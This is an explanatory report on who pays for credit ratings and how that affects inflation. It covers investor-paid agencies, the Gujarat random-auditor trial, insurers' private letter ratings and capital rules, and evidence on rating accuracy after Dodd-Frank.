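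Punishment seems to have worked less well than competition from an agency that issuers don't pay. *Punishment on the Rating Agencies* (2022) finds that when regulators suspended the license of Dagong, an established agency, the suspension deterred it only briefly and its ratings were worse afterwards. Dagong may have relapsed because it needed to win back clients it had lost during the suspension.

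### Why investors do not simply pay

If investor-paid ratings push other agencies to rate more accurately, investors as a group should be willing to pay for more of them, but each investor would prefer somebody else to pay. Suppose a rating costs $500,000 to produce and is worth $10,000 to each of 200 funds, or $2 million in total. One hundred subscriptions at $5,000 each would cover the cost. But any one fund can cancel and wait for the rating to leak, or watch the bond's price fall when the subscribers sell. If enough funds do this, the agency closes, and all 200 lose a rating that was worth more to them than it cost to produce.

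Xia found that S&P's ratings improved after Egan-Jones began covering the same issuers. This worsens the free-rider problem for investor-paid agencies. S&P publishes its ratings for free, so investors who never paid Egan-Jones share the benefit of its work.

*The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models direct competition between issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies. The investor-paid agency produces more accurate ratings but does not take over the market, partly because of free-riding and partly because investors have to pay for a rating before they know whether they will buy the bond. A fund that looks at 40 new bonds and buys five has paid for 35 ratings of bonds it doesn't own, whereas an issuer can pay for one rating and show it to everybody.

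Bongaerts also concludes that investor-paid ratings make society worse off, because they duplicate work that the issuer's agency has already done. That seems too harsh if the duplication also makes the issuer's agency more careful, as the evidence from the United States and China suggests. But investors can spend too much on ratings as well as too little. Suppose two funds split a hundred $1 million bonds at random, and two of the bonds will default and pay nothing. Each fund expects to lose $1 million. If one fund buys accurate ratings for $300,000, it can avoid both bad bonds, and the other fund ends up with them. The first fund gains $700,000 and the second loses an extra $1 million, so together they are $300,000 worse off, because the ratings shifted the default losses without reducing them.

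Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2016), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, compare ratings ordered by the firm being rated, by investors, and by a planner who wants the best result for everyone. In their model, nobody can observe how hard the agency works, so its pay has to depend on how its ratings turn out. Errors are largest when the firm orders the rating. Investors get more accurate ratings, though less accurate than the planner would choose, and they order ratings too often.

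The model therefore supports investor payment for its accuracy but not for its cost. Even under the best contract in the model, the agency is slow to admit its mistakes, because rewarding it for its original rating conflicts with rewarding it for revising that rating. So the slowness that Cornaggia and Cornaggia found at Moody's is not in itself proof that issuers corrupted the agency.

### What paying investors want

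Investors may also want something other than an accurate rating. A fund that owns a bond gains if its price rises, and a fund that has bet against it gains if the price falls. When the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones in January 2013, it found that the agency had falsely claimed not to know its subscribers' positions. Its staff knew some clients' holdings, and at least three times somebody passed the information to Sean Egan, its founder and main analyst. These details come from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). They show that the agency had the means to favor clients, but they don't show that it did.

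The blog post mainly describes an experiment in which Tang, Peytcheva and Li asked graduate business students to act as analysts at an investor-paid agency. Each student rated two companies, one that a credit model put above investment grade and one that it put below. The researchers told some students that an important client had a long position and others that it had a short one. They also varied how sophisticated the company's other investors were.

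In an experiment, students gave higher ratings when the client held a long position and lower ratings when it held a short one. The bias appeared for both the safer and the riskier company, and it was smaller where the other investors were more sophisticated. Students have no professional reputation to protect, and a real agency could keep its analysts from learning clients' positions. The experiment shows that a client's position can influence raters who know it, which is a good argument for withholding that information from analysts.

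The conflict of interest is also less of a problem for investors when subscribers pay than when issuers do. Issuers almost always want higher ratings. An agency with 200 subscribers, some long and some short, faces no consistent pressure to rate higher or lower, unless a few large clients provide most of its income. But investors' interests can also align, as when banks and insurers all want high ratings because these reduce their capital charges.

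### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers tested what happens when neither the party being examined nor the users of the report choose the examiner. Since 1996 the state had required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and the plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year trial, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories.

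The old system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could ban them for false reports. No audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, a stricter limit than the European rule on re-securitizations. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $500) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking the measurements.

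The researchers picked about half the plants at random and changed four things for them.

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the study had funded.
3. Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
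4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had put 73% of the readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading was least likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

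The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at those that had hired them. This is strong evidence that the false reports came from the arrangement rather than the character of the auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Part of the difference was due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system,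 and the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings. The finding on pollution is therefore considerably less certain than the finding on false reports.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the trial had no randomized comparison for it. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part needed the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain from being known as lenient, even with some re-checks. An assigned auditor could take a bribe if there were no re-checks, and couldn't have afforded to measure anything on the old fee.

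The old system's failure is also evidence about rotation, which Europe never really tested. Plants in Gujarat had to change auditors every few years but could choose the next one, and false reporting was routine. Rotation evidently does little when the client picks the next auditor.

In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of environmental auditors to plants across the state. Software makes the assignments, and neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence them. Plants pay a fixed amount. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

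### How much carries over to ratings

The trial resembles the Franken-Wicker board most closely in the way it chose the examiner, and least in the way it checked the work.

| Gujarat trial | Franken-Wicker board |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Assignment by a published method, such as a lottery |
| Plants had to use the assigned auditor | Issuers could buy more ratings from agencies they chose |
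| Flat fee from a central pool | Issuer pays, and agencies normally set their own fees |
| Independent repeat of 20% of readings | Yearly comparison of the agencies' records |
| Bonus for accuracy in the second year | More assignments for agencies that did well |

Who pays is probably the least important difference between the trial and the board proposal. Under the 2015 rules, plants in Gujarat pay for their own audits, much as issuers would have paid for ratings under the board. It matters more that the payer can't choose the examiner or vary the fee. The additional ratings are a bigger problem for the comparison, because a plant in the trial could not hire a friendlier auditor and submit a second report alongside an unwelcome one.

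Auditors were also keen to take part because the trial paid more than the market did, and more applied than the researchers could use. The large rating agencies, by contrast, opposed assignment and already earned good fees without it. Learning a large company's finances also takes longer than sampling emissions from a chimney. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an examiner has to get to know the client, which would suit corporate ratings better than one-off mortgage deals.

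The re-checks are the hardest part to copy for credit ratings. A college can measure a plant's waste water again ten days later, but nobody can measure the default risk of a AAA tranche that way. A second agency could re-rate a random fifth of deals, but its agreement with the first would prove little if both believed that house prices could only rise.

Inspectors could still repeat the parts of a rating that have a right answer. They could verify a sample of borrowers' incomes, or run the agency's published model on the same loans and compare the result with the rating it gave. Such a check would have caught the extra 12 percentage points of AAA debt that Griffin and Tang found in CDOs, but not a rating that followed a bad model exactly.

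## When investors want high ratings because of capital rules

Charging investors for ratings reduces rating inflation only if investors want accurate ratings. Banks and insurers often want high ones, because regulators set a lower capital charge, the amount of their own money they must hold, for highly rated debt. US life insurers now own hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds whose ratings only a few parties can see. Some insurers order and pay for these ratings themselves, so researchers can use them to test whether changing who pays is enough to reduce inflation.

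### What a rating is worth if nobody believes it

A US life insurer's capital charge for a bond depends on the bond's rating. *Life RBC C-1 factors* (Kelkar, Ng and colleagues, 2021) lists the charges that took effect at the end of 2021. The table shows some of them for a $100 million bond, before tax and before adjustments for the size and diversity of the insurer's portfolio.

| Rating | Charge | Capital for a $100 million bond |
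|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82% | $0.82 million |
| BBB | 1.52% | $1.52 million |
| BBB-minus | 2.17% | $2.17 million |
| BB-plus | 3.15% | $3.15 million |
| BB | 4.54% | $4.54 million |

A downgrade from BBB-minus to BB-plus, one notch below investment grade, requires the insurer to hold an extra $0.98 million in capital. Under the old rules, which had only six charges, the same downgrade required an extra $3.2 million. The 2021 reform introduced 20 charges and spread that increase over several notches.

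Suppose everyone, including the borrower and the insurer, thinks a bond deserves BB, but an agency rates it BBB. The insurer's capital charge falls by about $3 million. Insurers usually hold several times the minimum, and one that holds four times the charge frees about $12 million of capital. If capital costs the insurer 6 percentage points a year more than the insurer earns on it, the higher rating is worth roughly $700,000 a year. The insurer can pass half of that to the borrower by accepting a slightly lower interest rate, which leaves both better off. The insurer's customers lose because less capital backs their annuities and life insurance.

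Insurers look beyond ratings when doing so is profitable. Under the old rules, AAA and A-minus bonds had the same capital charge, and a 2015 study by Becker and Ivashina found that among bonds with the same charge, insurers favored the riskier ones with higher yields. They could evidently tell which bonds were riskier, and they used the ratings to determine how much capital they needed.

Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) model the use of ratings in regulation in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*. Investors in the model are rational and know the agency's incentives. Favorable regulatory treatment of highly rated debt always increases the amount of debt that is highly rated, but it can make ratings more or less informative. If the regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and just sells high ratings.

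In a simplified example, an agency can examine ten bonds, six of which are good. Investors will pay $50,000 per bond to know which ones are good, and a high rating also saves them $30,000 in capital costs. If the agency examines the bonds and gives only the six good ones a high rating, it can charge up to $480,000. If it gives all ten a high rating, the ratings contain no information, and it can charge only for the capital saving, $300,000. But if the capital saving rises to $150,000 per bond, the agency can charge $1.2 million for rating only the good bonds highly and $1.5 million for rating all ten highly. Rating all ten highly earns the agency more once the saving exceeds $75,000 per bond.

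An agency's reputation offers little protection against inflated ratings here, because these investors know the ratings are too high and buy the securities for that reason.

### Removing ratings from federal rules

Congress tried to reduce this demand in Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act. Congress told every federal agency to review its rules within a year, remove references to credit ratings, and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness it thought appropriate. The law professor Frank Partnoy had argued in 2009 that overdependence on ratings was a primary cause of the crisis, and wanted the government to stop requiring them.

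Regulators replaced ratings in several ways. Since 2013, national banks have had to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer has an adequate capacity to repay. The SEC changed its rules for money market funds in 2015 so that a fund must decide whether an investment carries minimal credit risk. For structured securities, bank regulators adopted a formula based mainly on the capital charge for the underlying loans, how many of the loans are in trouble, and where the tranche stands in the order of losses.

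These replacements have their own weaknesses. A bank that assesses the bonds it holds has the same interest in a favorable result as a bank that shops for a rating. The formula for structured securities is harder to influence, but a new pool of recklessly made mortgages can look much like a pool of carefully made ones until borrowers start missing payments. The 2013 bank capital rules set the same capital charge for all corporate bonds, whatever their quality, which removes the reason to seek an inflated rating but encourages banks to hold riskier debt.

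Section 939A did not cover life insurers, because the states regulate them. State regulators coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which still relies on ratings for most bonds. The NAIC would need a huge staff to assess those bonds itself. Life insurers held 284,676 different bonds at some point between late 2020 and the end of 2024 (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*). At one working day per bond, a thousand analysts would need more than a year to examine them all once.

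Section 939A also did not cover private contracts. Pension funds and other investors often tell their managers to buy only investment-grade bonds, and index providers use ratings to decide which bonds to include. A written mandate needs a simple test that both sides can check, and a manager's own opinion of a bond doesn't work well as one.

### The NAIC's mortgage models

The NAIC stopped using ratings for one troubled class of debt before Dodd-Frank. It hired the asset manager PIMCO in 2009 to estimate losses on residential mortgage securities, and BlackRock in 2010 to do the same for commercial ones. Neither the issuer nor the insurer could choose the modeler, so they could not shop for ratings.

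It also changed what the capital charge measured. A rating applies to the whole debt, but the new charge depended on the loss the model projected relative to the security's value on the insurer's books. Suppose a mortgage tranche with a face value of $100 million is now rated CCC, and the model projects that it will repay $70 million. If the insurer has already written it down to $70 million, the model projects no further loss, and the tranche gets the lowest charge, about 0.4%, which requires about $0.3 million of capital. Under the old rating-based charge for CCC debt, the insurer would have needed more than $15 million.

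It is reasonable to give an insurer credit for losses it has already recognized. But capital is supposed to cover losses that are worse than expected, and $0.3 million covers almost none. If house prices fall further and the tranche repays $60 million, the insurer loses another $10 million.

Becker and Opp calculated in 2013 that the change had reduced insurers' capital requirements for these securities from about $19 billion to about $4 billion by the end of 2012. They found no evidence that PIMCO or BlackRock had used the new system to profit from trading. A later study by Becker and coauthors, which Gschossmann and colleagues summarize, found that insurers became more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities, especially if they were short of capital. Independent modelers had replaced the agencies, but capital requirements were now lenient because of the regulator's own formula.

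The NAIC's new capital charges for collateralized loan obligations (CLOs) still depend mainly on the rating, with the thickness of the tranche as a secondary factor, according to the law firm Sidley (2026). CLOs are structured securities backed by loans to companies. Thickness matters because the same loss takes a larger share of a thin tranche. If a tranche makes up 2% of the pool, a loss of 2% of the pool beyond what the tranches below it can absorb would wipe it out. The same loss would take a tenth of the value of a tranche ten times as thick. The charges apply from the end of 2026, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

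### Private letter ratings and who pays for them

An agency shows a private letter rating only to the issuer and a limited set of investors. It lowers an insurer's capital charge just as a public rating does. Life insurers' holdings of privately rated debt grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios, according to Columbia Business School research reported by Institutional Investor.

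There can be legitimate reasons to keep a rating private. Insurers say that it protects confidential information about borrowers, and a public rating is of little use if only three insurers own the bond. But secrecy also removes a check on the agency, because outsiders can't compare a private rating with the bond's price. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) shows in a model that market prices make agencies more careful by exposing their errors.

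Sources disagree about who pays for private ratings. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, treats the investor as the customer. Gschossmann and colleagues say that the agency issues the letter to the issuer or to a small group of investors. KBRA, formerly Kroll, is one of the largest private raters, and it states in its standard disclaimer that issuers, insurers, guarantors and underwriters pay it to assign ratings. ("Insurers" may mean companies that guarantee bonds, not life insurers that buy them.) At Egan-Jones, the insurer whose large order threatened to break the SEC's 10% revenue limit was clearly a paying customer.

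Issuers pay for some private letter ratings and investors pay for others, and there seem to be no public figures on how many of each. Who pays may also matter less than usual, because an insurer wants a high rating to reduce its capital charge and a borrower wants one to attract the insurer. Some asset managers arrange private loans and also own life insurers, so companies in the same group can be on both sides of the deal.

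When Egan-Jones sold ratings to subscribers who wanted early warnings, S&P's ratings seemed to improve for issuers that Egan-Jones also covered. But it is now heavily involved in private ratings, and Gschossmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bonsall and coauthors that found its ratings more optimistically biased. In July 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the agency about reports that roughly 20 analysts had graded more than 3,000 private investments, or about 150 each. That workload would leave little time for careful analysis, though the reports don't prove that the ratings were too high.

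### Three studies of private ratings

Three groups of researchers published studies of private ratings in 2026, and all found the ratings too high on average. They used similar data from insurers' regulatory filings but looked for inflated ratings in different ways. One of the studies, Li, Oh and Ricciardi's *Rating Without Market Discipline*, came from Columbia.

| Study | Comparison | Main result |
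|---|---|---|
| Li, Oh and Ricciardi | Later write-downs on privately and publicly rated bonds with the same grade | Private ratings two to three notches too high |
| Drexler and Polacek | Yields, defaults and resale prices of bonds with the same grade | Extra yield worth about three notches, partly for illiquidity |
| Gschossmann and colleagues | Capital charges on bonds from the same issuer in the same year | Charge 1.9 percentage points lower with a private rating |

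The Columbia researchers found that privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated bonds with the same grade. According to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, the loss rates were below 1%, but the years studied were fairly good for borrowers. Agencies also downgraded the privately rated bonds less often, even though more of them suffered losses. The researchers estimate that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if the capital charges matched the actual risk.

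Drexler and Polacek found that insurers earned yields 1.26 percentage points higher on privately rated bonds than on similar publicly rated bonds with the same grade. That is roughly the difference in yield between public bonds rated A-minus and BBB-minus, which are three notches apart. The premium was about 2.2 points for publicly issued company bonds with private ratings but only about 0.6 points for privately placed bonds, which were roughly three times as common in the sample.

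Ratings measure credit risk, but investors also demand a higher yield on bonds that are hard to sell, so a higher yield does not necessarily mean that the rating is wrong. Drexler and Polacek therefore looked separately at defaults and resale prices. The default rate was about half a percentage point higher for privately rated bonds overall, which they equate to one notch. Large sales by insurers also reduced a bond's price by more if its rating was private. They estimate the total cost of illiquidity at about 0.47 percentage points of yield if insurers sold all their holdings of a bond.

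One notch around BBB corresponds to about 0.57 points of yield in their data. Default risk and illiquidity together would account for about 1.04 of the 1.26 points, and default risk makes up a little over half of that. Illiquidity is a good reason to doubt that the three-notch figure measures inflation across all privately rated bonds. But it doesn't rule out inflation of that size among the safer ones. In the better-rated half of the sample, the default gap was 1.3 points, which alone corresponds to three notches.

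These estimates rest on only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds, and the gap for the whole sample is barely distinguishable from chance. Still, a bond's yield at purchase predicted whether it would default, and once Drexler and Polacek accounted for the yield, a private rating added almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with accurate ratings. The buyers had apparently priced the extra risk correctly while using a rating that understated it, much like the buyers of the BB bond with a BBB rating in the earlier example.

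Companies that get private ratings may differ from those that get public ones, so Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds from the same issuer in the same year, controlling for features such as collateral and maturity. The privately rated bond had a capital charge 1.9 percentage points lower than the publicly rated one. On a $100 million bond, that reduces the capital the insurer must hold by $1.9 million, which is more than the entire charge for a BBB bond.

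Yields on the two kinds of bond from the same issuer did not differ significantly, which suggests that their risk was similar. However, the estimate is imprecise enough that the privately rated bonds could have been somewhat safer. The comparison also covers only issuers with both kinds of bond, and many private borrowers have no public rating.

Gschossmann and colleagues tested whether capital rules drove the demand by calculating how much the 2021 reform would have raised each insurer's capital charges if the insurer had kept its old bonds. Insurers for which this increase was one standard deviation larger raised the privately rated share of their bonds by 0.77 percentage points more, compared with an average share of only 1.57% before the reform. Insurers with little spare capital reacted most. The insurers most affected by the reform moved into bonds with better ratings, but about half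 of the improvement disappears after correcting for inflated private ratings.

Drexler and Polacek also found that the insurers facing the largest increases bought more privately rated debt, but the two studies differ on timing. Drexler and Polacek found that large insurers reacted as early as 2018, in anticipation of the reform, and that the effect peaked in 2021 and disappeared by 2025. Gschossmann and colleagues found no significant reaction before the reform, then one that grew until the end of 2024. The difference may be partly due to how the studies define exposure to the reform, but it remains unclear whether the incentive still affects what insurers buy.

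Studies also differ on which bonds have inflated ratings. The Columbia study's strongest results are for speculative-grade debt, while Drexler and Polacek find the default gap only among the better-rated bonds. Rating inflation on average looks fairly well established, but the evidence is too thin to determine how many notches a regulator should take off a particular bond's rating.

### KBRA's reply and the withdrawn comparison

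In a June 2026 reply for KBRA, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) object that the Columbia study counts accounting write-downs instead of defaults and treats a one-dollar write-down the same as a multimillion-dollar one. They also criticize the study for assuming that every private rating is two notches too high, when its strongest evidence comes from speculative-grade bonds, about 10% of the total. The data also do not identify the agencies, so a careful agency could be blamed for a lax one's ratings.

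The objection to using write-downs is fair, but the Chicago researchers used defaults and also found inflated ratings. The objection to the two-notch assumption is stronger. The NAIC receives the private rating letters and could largely settle the matter by publishing each agency's record. KBRA and Morningstar DBRS both say they apply the same standards to private and public ratings.

Cox and colleagues also argue that the missing capital would be small. They put the Columbia estimate at about $4 billion, or 0.5% of the industry's capital of about $753 billion. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate $7.3 billion to $8.1 billion, but that is still only about 1%, so private ratings do not seem to threaten the solvency of the whole industry.

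An industry average can hide weak companies, though. Six life insurers had private ratings on more than half of their bonds at the end of 2024. If an insurer has $10 billion of bonds, half of them privately rated, and the capital charges on that half are 1.9 percentage points too low, its capital requirement is $95 million too low. The danger depends on how much spare capital the insurer has, and the insurers with the least have the strongest reason to seek high ratings.

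The dispute began with a smaller comparison by the NAIC. Its staff looked at 109 securities that they had graded themselves and that agencies had later rated privately, and found that the private ratings were three notches higher on average. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported the staff's warning that using such ratings without adjustment could leave insurers with too little capital. After complaints from the industry, the NAIC withdrew the report for further editorial work, and by June 2026 it had not published a new version. (Gschossmann and colleagues date the withdrawal to May 2025, but KBRA says that it happened months before December 2024.)

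KBRA points out that the 109 securities came from a total of 8,152, but how they were selected is a bigger problem than how few there were. An insurer has little reason to buy a private rating unless it is unhappy with the NAIC's grade and wants a more generous one. The sample therefore probably overstates how inflated private ratings are in general, but it is quite good evidence of rating shopping, this time by or for the investor. The Columbia study found the same pattern in a larger dataset. When bonds moved from the NAIC's own grading to a private rating, their grades rose more than four times as often as they fell.

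Fitch used the NAIC's figures in December 2024 to criticize smaller agencies, and KBRA replied that Fitch was trying to break into the private market. Both agencies have a commercial interest in the argument, so neither is neutral.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, also warned in October 2025 that having small agencies do so much private rating work could lead to inflated ratings. According to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*, it has described private ratings as "systematically" inflated compared with public ones. The International Monetary Fund has focused on the growth of the small agencies. By its figures, as reported by Institutional Investor, specialized firms rated about 2,000 private securities in 2019 and 7,000 in 2023, while the three large agencies stayed at about 1,000.

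### The power to challenge a rating

Since 2022, insurers have had to give the NAIC a report explaining how the rating agency reached each private rating, although the NAIC did not enforce the rule until the end of 2024. An insurer without a report may have to use a default grade with a capital charge of 23.8%. For a $100 million bond rated BBB, the capital requirement would rise from $1.52 million to $23.8 million, so insurers have a strong reason to comply. However, the report can't by itself make the rating accurate.

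Since January 1, 2026, state regulators and NAIC staff have also been able to contest a rating that they consider an unreasonable assessment of risk. They may compare it with other agencies' ratings of similar debt, compare the bond's yield with those of other bonds with the same grade, or make their own assessment. The yield test is promising because yields predicted defaults better than private ratings did. But regulators would have to allow for illiquidity, or they would penalize accurate ratings of bonds that are merely hard to sell.

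Challenging ratings one at a time still leaves insurers free to try again with the next bond. The NAIC is therefore working on a way to test agencies' ratings more generally, and could bar an agency with persistent problems. That would put the agency's income from every insurer at risk, a much larger penalty than having one bond's rating overturned.

A June 2026 cyberattack on the NAIC's grading system has made oversight harder, and the NAIC has extended the filing deadlines for private ratings (Recamara, 2026, *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach*). Insurers are also resisting stricter rules. In October, life insurers opposed a proposed change to the charges for asset-backed securities (St. Clair, 2026, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*). ICLE, a law and economics think tank, warns in a white paper that overly cautious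 charges could keep insurers out of useful investments and raise costs without making insurers safer. That is a good argument against charging every private bond as if its rating were three notches too high, but it is not an argument against checking the ratings.

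## Whether ratings became more accurate after the reforms

Ratings of ordinary American companies were more accurate after the financial crisis than before it, but most of the improvement came before the Dodd-Frank Act became law. Agencies continued to give commercial mortgage securities generous ratings to win business. European banks got lower ratings after the EU tightened its rules, but lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate.

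### What a fair test needs

Comparing ratings before and after a reform can mislead because the economy changes too. Suppose an agency rates 1,000 companies BB and never changes its standards. In a recession 40 default within a year, and in the recovery only five do. If a BB rating counts as a false warning when the company does not default, the share of false warnings rises from 96% to 99.5%. A fair test should therefore cover a full credit cycle both before and after the reform. Researchers have not had such a test for Dodd-Frank, because the only American recession after 2010 came in 2020 and lasted two months.

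A comparison group of similar debts that the reform did not affect would also help. The pollution trial in Gujarat had a comparison group, but Dodd-Frank applied to every registered agency on the same day. Researchers have had to use substitutes, such as ratings from an agency that investors pay, or several agencies' ratings of the same security.

The hardest problem is separating the effects of the new laws from those of other changes at the time. Agencies embarrassed by the crisis might have taken more care even without new laws, and investors might have ignored their ratings even if the ratings improved. The economic recovery also strengthened companies' finances. The mix of issuers changed too, because the lenders that had made the worst mortgages went out of business and the market for private mortgage securities nearly disappeared.

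### More cautious ratings of companies

The best-known study of Dodd-Frank found that it made corporate ratings worse. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) examined 26,625 rating announcements on bonds of American non-financial companies from January 2006 to May 2012. It divided the period at July 21, 2010, because the Act's provisions on private lawsuits and SEC penalties took effect that day, while most of the rest still needed detailed rules.

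After the Act, the odds that a bond had a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times as high as before, for companies with similar finances. The odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high, which is a smaller increase in probability. For example, if the chance of a false warning was 45% before the Act, it would rise to about 60%.

Investors also reacted less to downgrades. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.023% around a downgrade before the Act and 0.654% after it. The average fall in share prices went from 2.461% to 1.248%, though that change is statistically weaker. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

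Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. Suppose an agency is undecided between BBB-minus and BB-plus for a company. If it chooses BBB-minus and the company defaults, investors may sue and the SEC may investigate. If it chooses BB-plus and the company survives, the company pays more interest, but nobody sues the agency. An agency that fears penalties will therefore lean toward BB-plus.

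The idea comes from the economist Stephen Morris's model of political correctness. An adviser who is afraid of looking prejudiced gives the safe recommendation whatever the evidence, so the listener learns nothing from it. Defensive downgrades could similarly dilute the information in ratings. Suppose ten downgrades each contain bad news that lowers a bond's price by 1%. If the agency adds five purely defensive ones and investors can't tell them apart, the average fall is 0.67%, close to what the study found after the Act.

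The changes were far larger in the quarter of industries where Fitch had the smallest market share. There the odds of a false warning rose to about 8.2 times their earlier level, against 1.35 times in other industries, and the average price fall after a downgrade shrank from 1.485% to 0.402%. Moody's and S&P expect higher future profits where they face less competition, so they have more reputation to protect. If the Act had mainly removed inflated ratings, the largest changes should have come where Fitch was strong, because that is where Becker and Milbourn had found the most inflation. (Bae, Kang and Wang dispute that Fitch's share affects ratings at all, which would weaken this test.)

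This is weak evidence that accuracy fell. Nearly every speculative-grade rating counts as a false warning, so the test almost repeats the earlier one of whether ratings were lower. More cautious ratings should miss fewer defaults, but the study could not measure this benefit because no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year.

In the raw figures, however, the share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% after the Act, and the average rating improved from about BB-plus to BBB-minus. The study's conclusion that ratings should have improved more, given how much companies' finances had recovered, depends on a statistical estimate of what rating each company deserved.

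Dimitrov and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to structured securities. The Federal Reserve was intervening heavily in that market, private mortgage securities had collapsed, and the government had taken control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They thought these events would make it hard to attribute any change in the ratings to Dodd-Frank.

### Better rankings and fewer missed defaults

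A broader set of measures gives a much better picture of corporate ratings. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016) compared three periods using every outstanding rating on nonfinancial companies' bonds, not just new announcements.

| Measure | 2004 to June 2007 | July 2007 to June 2009 | July 2009 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 0.782 | 0.930 | 0.923 |
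| Missed defaults, as a share of defaults | 27.1% | 0% | 0% |
| False warnings, as a share of bonds that survived | 41.5% | 38.1% | 33.7% |
| Bonds downgraded by more than three notches in a year | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Ranking accuracy measures how early defaults appear when bonds are ordered from the worst rating to the best. Random ratings would score 0.5, and almost perfect ones would score close to 1. On the Gini ratio that agencies publish, accuracy improved from roughly 56% to 85%.

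A few companies may account for much of the large fall in missed defaults. deHaan counts each agency's rating of each bond separately, so a company with 20 bonds, each rated by two agencies, would count 40 times. There were 303 such observations of default before the crisis, and the agencies missed about 82 of them. Like the study of Dodd-Frank, deHaan's study leaves out financial companies, so the investment-grade ratings that Lehman Brothers held until it failed in September 2008 don't count against the agencies.

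Ratings also gave earlier warning of defaults during and after the crisis, and they changed less erratically after it. The only significant decline in performance in any test was a rise in false warnings during the crisis, after controlling for company and bond characteristics.

Yet lenders relied on the ratings less after the crisis. Interest rates on corporate loans followed ratings less closely, and fewer loan contracts tied the interest rate to a rating. deHaan attributes this to the damage that the mortgage ratings did to the agencies' reputations, since the corporate ratings carried the same names and letters. Fitch had played a smaller part in the scandal, and reliance on its ratings fell less. Lenders began to return to ratings later in the period, after the ratings had performed well for several years.

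This could also explain the weaker price reactions. If investors stop trusting an agency, its downgrades will move prices less even if they have become more accurate. But it doesn't explain the increase in false warnings, since that measure does not depend on what investors believe.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' raw figures are more alike than their conclusions. When deHaan looked only at announcements, as the study of Dodd-Frank had done, the share of false warnings fell from 49.2% before the crisis to 37.8% after it. But once the researchers adjusted for the condition of the companies, the odds of a false warning among announcements fell by about 35% in deHaan's study and rose by 84% in the Dodd-Frank study.

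The studies use different baselines. Dimitrov and colleagues compare the period after the Act with 2006 to July 2010, which includes the whole crisis, whereas deHaan compares it with the years before the crisis and treats the crisis separately. Dimitrov and colleagues also adjust for how much a company's share price fluctuates. deHaan leaves this adjustment out of the main tests because many failing companies' shares stop trading before the companies default.

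The starting point could matter because agencies try not to change ratings with every upturn or downturn in the economy. Suppose a company's share price becomes very unstable in 2008 and calms down in 2011, and an agency rates the company BB throughout. A statistical model that predicts ratings from share prices might predict B in 2008 and BBB in 2011. Compared with those predictions, the agency would appear too generous before the Act and too strict after it, although it gave the same rating in both years.

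This is only a possible explanation, and there is evidence against it. Dimitrov and colleagues added the size of the economy, stock market returns and expected profits to their model, and the results held. They also found that ratings became lower and false warnings more common after the 2001 recession, which suggests that some caution is normal after a recession. But in that case the change was not tied to Fitch's share of an industry, and downgrades kept their effect on share prices.

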